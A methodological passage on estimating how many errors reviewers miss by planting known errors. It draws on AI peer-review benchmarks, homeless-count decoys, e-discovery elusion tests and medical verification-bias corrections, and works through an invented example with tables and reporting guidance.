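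Errors serious enough to make an author withdraw a paper are most comparable to the contradictions of main claims. Dividing 26% by 70% gives a detectability ratio of 0.37, and with the stricter rule it would be 0.23. At those ratios, Mills's formula would find only about 15% or 8% of the natural errors that remain. This is the clearest evidence so far that AI reviewers catch planted errors more often than natural ones, but several other differences could account for part of the gap:

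- **Field.** The planted errors were in AI papers, while most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics. The review systems had been designed for machine-learning conferences.
- **Length.** The system reads at most ten pages of a paper's main text closely, so it may never have reached some of the faulty proofs.
- **Vague answer keys.** One author's comment mentions only a flaw in "Lemma 9". The review said that the proof relied on an unconvincing algorithm in Lemma 9, and the judge did not accept this as an exact match.
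- **Visible editing.** People who read 50 of the planted contradictions thought that 34% did not fit the surrounding text, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

The last difference is a real fault in the planted errors and would make them easier to catch. The first three may make the natural errors look harder to catch than they are. But the natural errors could also look easier than they are, because the withdrawn papers and their comments were public before the model's release. The researchers turned off web searches for this test, but the model could have seen some of the comments in training. The collection also leaves out errors that nobody has found, which are probably harder to catch.

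The gap between planted and natural errors is much smaller for the older systems. Their best result on the withdrawn papers was 18% under the lenient rule and 9% under the strict one, compared with roughly 18% on the most serious contradictions. Progress since then seems to have been far greater on planted errors than on natural ones. The detectability ratio may therefore change with each new model, even if the errors stay the same.

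### Models, instructions and judges

An AI reviewer's catch rate depends on the model and its instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the errors in astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37%. They raised Claude Code's from 29% to 61%, partly because it began writing programs to check the numbers, which it had already been free to do. When Teo and colleagues replaced the GPT model in an older review system with Claude Sonnet 4, the system's catch rate rose considerably, although the new model also received the whole paper instead of a shortened version.

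These tests used models from 2025 and the first half of 2026, so the catch rates are already out of date. A fair comparison of planted and natural errors has to use the same model, instructions and number of reviews for both. It is also unfair to compare the 71% of errors that the best AI reviewer caught in psychology papers with the 29% that *BMJ* reviewers caught in the first trial report, because the errors were different and the *BMJ* reviewers had not been asked to list every one.

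Finally, all three benchmarks used a language model to decide whether a comment identified the planted error. For one paper, a researcher on *Auditing AI peer reviewers* checked 132 of these decisions without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models gave credit where the researcher did not, which raised the average catch rate for that paper from 31% to 35%. The model that Teo and colleagues used as a judge was too strict. In a trial, it almost never gave credit for an error that was not there, but it missed 13% of the correct detections. If it missed the same share throughout the benchmark, a measured catch rate of 70% would mean a true rate of about 81%.

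Natural errors are harder to judge because the answer key may be one vague sentence, whereas an organizer who planted an error has the exact original and altered text. Planting errors in the withdrawn papers would remove many of these differences, since the same reviewer would face both kinds of error in the same paper. The organizer could then describe the planted errors as briefly as the authors described their own, so that the judge would have equally little information about both.

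## Correcting the estimate and reporting it

This invented example goes from raw counts to a published result. An organizer takes a document of 780 passages and plants one error in each of 80 passages. Forty are factual errors, such as a wrong date, and 40 are reasoning errors, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow. Two reviewers separately read the whole document. Between them, they catch 48 of the planted errors and find 56 natural errors in the 700 unaltered passages, not counting false alarms. To keep the arithmetic simple, no unaltered passage has more than one error.

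### One estimate for each type of error

| | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | Natural errors found | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40 | 32 | 80% | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Reasoning | 40 | 16 | 40% | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Sum of the two types | | | | 56 | 120 | 64 (53%) |
| Both types pooled | 80 | 48 | 60% | 56 | 93 | 37 (40%) |

The pooled estimate is lower because reasoning errors are harder to catch, and they make up about five in six of the natural errors but only half of the planted ones. The pooled catch rate of 60% is right for an even mix of factual and reasoning errors, but it would be 47% for the natural mix.

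Planting each type of error in the proportion found by earlier reviews would only partly solve this, because reviewers miss hard errors more often and those proportions therefore understate how common they are. Reasoning errors make up 71% of the natural errors found here. If they made up the same share of the planted errors, the pooled estimate would be about 109.

Splitting by type makes the estimate less precise. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 85 to 195 with separate estimates and 75 to 125 with pooled ones. The pooled interval is centered on the wrong number, so being narrower doesn't make it more trustworthy.

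With few planted errors, the pooled estimate can still be better than the split one. If the organizer had planted only ten errors of each type, the split estimate would typically be off by about 41, and the pooled estimate by about 33, even including its bias. With 40 of each type, the split estimate would typically be off by 23 and the pooled estimate by 29, so splitting is better.

Wang, Lysy and Béliveau (2024), in *Plant-Capture Methods for Estimating Population Size from Uncertain Plant Captures*, encountered the same problem in simulated street counts of homeless people. They divided the sites into easy ones, where counters found 90% of people, and hard ones, where they found 40%. With 300 homeless people and 30 planted decoys, the maximum-likelihood estimates averaged 313, but the 95% intervals averaged 358 people wide. They recommend separate estimates only when each class has enough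 decoys, and otherwise suggest a random-effects model.

Such a model assumes that the catch rates for different types of error vary around a common average. It pulls each type's rate toward that average, more strongly when the type has few planted errors. An organizer could roughly imitate this by adding ten imaginary planted errors to each type and counting six of them as caught, to match the overall rate of 60%. A type with one of five caught would move from 20% to 47%, while reasoning errors would move only from 40% to 44%. If reviewers had found ten natural errors of the first type, the estimated total would fall from 50 to 21. In a real model, the strength of the pull is estimated from the data.

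The organizer should choose the types before seeing the results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to try several ways of splitting and report the most flattering one.

### Auditing a random sample

Splitting the errors by type still assumes that planted and natural errors of the same type are equally easy to catch. To check this, the organizer has to find some natural errors without relying on the reviewers.

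Hopper, Shinn and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating numbers of unsheltered homeless people through plant-capture and postcount survey methods*, combined two such sources in New York City. They used decoys to estimate the share of visible homeless people the counters missed, but decoys standing in the open can't show how often counters miss people sleeping out of sight. After the count, they also surveyed people who used services.

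In the invented study, experts slowly check 100 of the 700 unaltered passages, chosen at random. They find 20 natural errors, of which the reviewers had caught eight. The catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 64%, compared with the 47% implied by the planted errors. The detectability ratio is 0.40/0.47, or 0.86. Dividing by the pooled rate of 60% would give 0.67, but much of the gap between 40% and 60% comes from the different mix of types among planted and natural errors. If the 40% is right, the 56 natural errors the reviewers found imply a total of 56/0.40 = 140, so they missed 84.

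Uncertainty about the audited catch rate alone means the ratio could be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.37. Reliably distinguishing a catch rate of 40% from one of 47% would take more than 400 audited errors, about three times as many as the document contains. An organizer who runs many similar reviews could collect that many over time.

A better calculation narrows the range somewhat. Epidemiologists who count cases of a disease sometimes add a random sample, called an *anchor stream*, to the cases that doctors or volunteers report. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives this estimator:

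N ≈ cases the ordinary system found + (cases only the sample found)/(share of the population sampled)

Here that is 56 + 12/(1/7) = 140, the same total as before. But the 56 errors are already known, so only the number missed is uncertain. Its 95% interval is roughly 47 to 136, which gives a catch rate of 29% to 54% and a detectability ratio of 0.62 to 1.17. These ranges still don't account for the uncertainty in the 47%.

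In this form of capture–recapture, the independence assumption holds by design because a random draw doesn't depend on which errors the reviewers noticed. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample after ordinary testing has closed, so that it can't affect who comes forward. For the same reason, reviewers should hand in their lists before anyone chooses the passages to audit. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) covers the case where the ordinary system records only positive results but the random sample also records negative ones, as in most reviews.

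### The elusion test

Lawyers use a similar audit. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones. In an *elusion test*, somebody reads a random sample of the documents the search set aside as irrelevant.

In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that an audit has to include discarded documents. An auditor who checks only selected documents, however many, would get the same results whether none or all of the discarded ones were relevant. In their example, a search of 100,000 sentences discards 70,000, and an auditor reads 300 of those. If none of the 300 is relevant, the auditor can be 97.5% confident that the search missed at most 853 relevant sentences. Finding one relevant sentence raises the limit to 1,287, and finding two raises it to 1,668.

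A July 2023 court order, reproduced in FindLaw's *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. The special master, a lawyer appointed to settle disputes over the evidence, applied that rate to all 662,502 discarded documents and estimated that about 530 were relevant. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% interval for that estimate is wide, from about 70 to 2,000.

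A new search term then turned up 28 more relevant documents, none of them in the sample. The special master considered this a reason to doubt the elusion test. But the sample contained only about one in 246 of the discarded documents, so it had an 89% chance of missing all 28, and finding them later is consistent with an estimate of 530. The result shows that a well-chosen search can find missed documents far more efficiently than random reading, but estimating how many there are requires random reading.

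A low elusion rate also does not mean a low miss rate. If 530 relevant documents remain, a search that found 500 missed more than half, while one that found 50,000 missed about 1%. The e-discovery trade group ACEDS warns in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate the share found, and recommends sampling the accepted ones too. Counting irrelevant accepted documents as finds inflates the catch rate, just as counting false alarms does.

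Samples of about 2,400 documents are customary because, as *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains, 2,399 are enough to estimate the elusion rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. But *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) puts the catch rate's margin of error at several times the advertised one, because that margin depends on how many *relevant* documents the sample contains.

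In an example from *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026), an expert read 1,000 randomly chosen documents from an archive of the opioid industry and considered 73 relevant. The original review had caught 64% of these, with an interval of 52% to 75%. The margin is about 12 points either way, although the sample is large enough to estimate the archive's share of relevant documents to within two points.

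Small samples can also bias the estimate. Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes a search that finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a catch rate of 25%. If an auditor reads 100 accepted and 100 discarded documents, the estimated catch rate averages 31%. About one time in 20, the discarded sample contains nothing relevant, so the estimate is 100%. Webber points out that this bias gives people who evaluate their own searches an incentive to use small samples.

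### When only some results are verified

Medical researchers face this problem when they verify most positive test results but few negative ones. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983, using an invented cancer-screening study of 500 people:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer in the biopsy | Estimated cancers among all patients |
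|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so most of the missed cancers are not in the data. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those without a biopsy had cancer as often as those with one. Under that assumption, the scan caught an estimated 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

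The same calculation works for a review, with the reviewers' decisions in place of scans and the audit in place of biopsies. It requires that only the scan result affects who gets a biopsy. If doctors order biopsies for patients who have normal scans but look ill, those patients will have cancer more often than others with normal scans. Likewise, an organizer who audits passages that look suspicious will overestimate how many errors the reviewers missed. Auditing a random sample of passages avoids this bias. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to several tests, which could represent several reviewers.

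The correction depends heavily on how many missed cases the biopsies find. If they had found two cancers instead of five among the 40 patients with normal scans, the corrected catch rate would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical-cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100% because it had no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the rate to 70%.

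Chance affects the invented audit's estimate less because the audit found 12 missed errors, but it still matters. If the audit had found eight missed errors, the catch rate would be 50%, and if it had found 16, the rate would be 33%.

Researchers introduce another bias when they verify positive and negative results by different methods. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better method for the positives makes a test look more accurate than it is. This could easily happen in a review if an expert carefully examines each reported error but an assistant skims the passages nobody flagged.

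### When the auditors miss errors too

Expert auditors with plenty of time still miss errors. The errors they miss are probably hard ones that the reviewers usually missed too, so the audit probably overestimates both the catch rate and the detectability ratio. If the auditors' misses were unrelated to the reviewers' misses, the 40% catch rate would still be right on average.

The organizer can test the auditors by mixing passages containing the 32 planted errors that the reviewers missed into the sample. If the auditors catch 24 of these, or 75%, then the 12 natural errors they found that the reviewers had missed would be about three quarters of all such errors in the sample, or about 16 in total. Scaling up to 700 passages gives 112 missed errors and 168 errors overall. The reviewers' estimated catch rate falls to 33% and the detectability ratio to 0.71.

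Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make a similar correction by dividing the upper limit on missed items by the lowest catch rate the auditors could have. In the invented study, this raises the limit from 136 to 181. The correction again assumes that planted errors resemble natural ones, this time for the auditors, and the catch rate of 24 out of 32 is uncertain, so the result is better treated as a sign of the bias's direction than as a final estimate.

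Auditors may also disagree with the reviewers about what counts as an error. In the opioid archive, the expert rejected 61% of the documents that the original reviewers had accepted. Cormack and Grossman note that the same expert judges some documents differently on another day, so they do not treat an expert's decisions as the truth. Having a second expert settle disputed cases helps if that expert also checks some undisputed ones.

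Auditors should not know what the reviewers decided. Grossman and Cormack compare auditors who do know to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. This is a good reason to include flagged passages in the sample, even though the organizer has already checked them. Otherwise, the auditors could guess that the reviewers had passed every passage in it.

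### Testing the overlap estimate with planted errors

So far, the study has treated the two reviewers as a team. Comparing their lists gives an overlap estimate, and because the number of planted errors is known, those errors can be used to check whether such an estimate can be trusted.

| Errors | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Both | Either | Overlap estimate | Total for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
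| Planted, factual | 24 | 20 | 12 | 32 | 40 | 40 (known) |
| Planted, reasoning | 12 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 20 | 40 (known) |
| Natural, factual | 12 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 20 | 20 (from planting) |
| Natural, reasoning | 30 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 50 | 100 (from planting) |

For factual errors, the overlap estimate matches the known total of 40 planted errors, and for natural errors it agrees with the estimate from planting. For reasoning errors, it gives only half the planted total, presumably because both reviewers catch the same few easy ones. The overlap estimate of 50 natural reasoning errors is therefore probably much too low. Without the planted errors, we could not detect this from the reviewers' lists, because the counts for planted reasoning errors and natural factual errors are identical even though the totals are 40 and about 20.

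The planted errors can also correct the overlap estimate. The overlap formula implies that the reviewers missed four planted reasoning errors, but they missed 24, six times as many. This factor is the odds ratio, which two lists of natural errors alone can't provide. Multiplying the formula's estimate of ten missed natural reasoning errors by six gives 60 missed, for a total of 100 including those the reviewers found.

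This correction assumes that planted and natural errors have the same odds ratio, but not the same catch rate, so it can help even when natural errors are somewhat harder to catch. But the ratio's 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 28, so the number of missed reasoning errors could be anywhere from 13 to 280. Forty planted errors are enough to show that the overlap estimate is too low, but too few to show by how much.

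Failing the test is good evidence that the overlap estimate should be corrected before it is published, but passing would not prove that the estimate works for natural errors, because they may vary more in difficulty than planted ones.

### What to report

Readers need enough detail to judge whether the planted errors fairly represented real ones and to recalculate the result under other assumptions. The right-hand column continues the invented study.

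| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| How the errors were made and checked | An editor wrote them, and two experts confirmed that all 80 were errors. Readers could not tell edited passages from untouched ones. |
| Types and catch rates | Factual: 32 of 40. Reasoning: 16 of 40. |
| Planting rate | 80 of 780 passages, which raised the share with an error from about 20% to 28%. |
| What the reviewers knew | Some passages might contain planted errors. They did not know how many or what kind. |
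| What counted as a catch | The reviewer had to say what was wrong, for planted and natural errors alike. |
| False alarms on clean items | The reviewers flagged 4 of the 80 passages that the auditors found sound: 5%, with an interval of 1% to 12%. |
| Natural errors | 56 found. Estimated total 120, with an interval of 85 to 195. The pooled estimate was 93. |
| Audit | 100 of 700 passages, chosen at random after the review. The auditors did not see the reviewers' lists. The reviewers had caught 8 of 20 errors. |

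Some catches will be doubtful, and the simplest way to deal with them is to calculate the estimate twice, first counting them all as caught and then as missed. In the 1990 US street count, some decoys did not know whether the counters had seen them, and Martin, Laska and colleagues used this approach in *Issues in the Use of a Plant-Capture Method*. In New York, 59 of the 94 decoys were definitely counted and 13 were unsure. Simple arithmetic gives about 1,530 homeless people at the survey sites if the 13 are treated as seen and about 1,880 if they are treated as missed. Wang and colleagues' model gives about 1,700.

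The report should also specify which stage of the process the catch rate describes. In Grossman and Cormack's example, a keyword search finds 70% of relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers keep 75% of what is left, so the whole process finds only 42%. Similarly, if an editor wrongly dismisses some of the errors reviewers report, the published document will contain more errors than the reviewers' catch rate suggests.

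If the organizer uses the audit to improve the instructions or retrain an AI reviewer, the old catch rate no longer applies. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress that a revised process needs a new audit, because the old one was used to make the revisions.

Finally, the result should appear under several detectability ratios. Dividing the estimate of 120 by each ratio gives the total:

| Detectability ratio | Estimated total | Rough interval | Missed |
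|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 200 | 140–325 | 144 (72%) |
| 0.8 | 150 | 105–245 | 94 (63%) |
| 1 | 120 | 85–195 | 64 (53%) |
| 1.2 | 100 | 70–165 | 44 (44%) |

Given the audit, 0.6 to 1.2 is a reasonable range here, but a study without an audit would need a wider one. A fair summary would be that the reviewers found 56 natural errors and probably missed more than that, with most of the missed ones being errors of reasoning. Reporting that "the reviewers missed 53% of the errors" would be far too precise.
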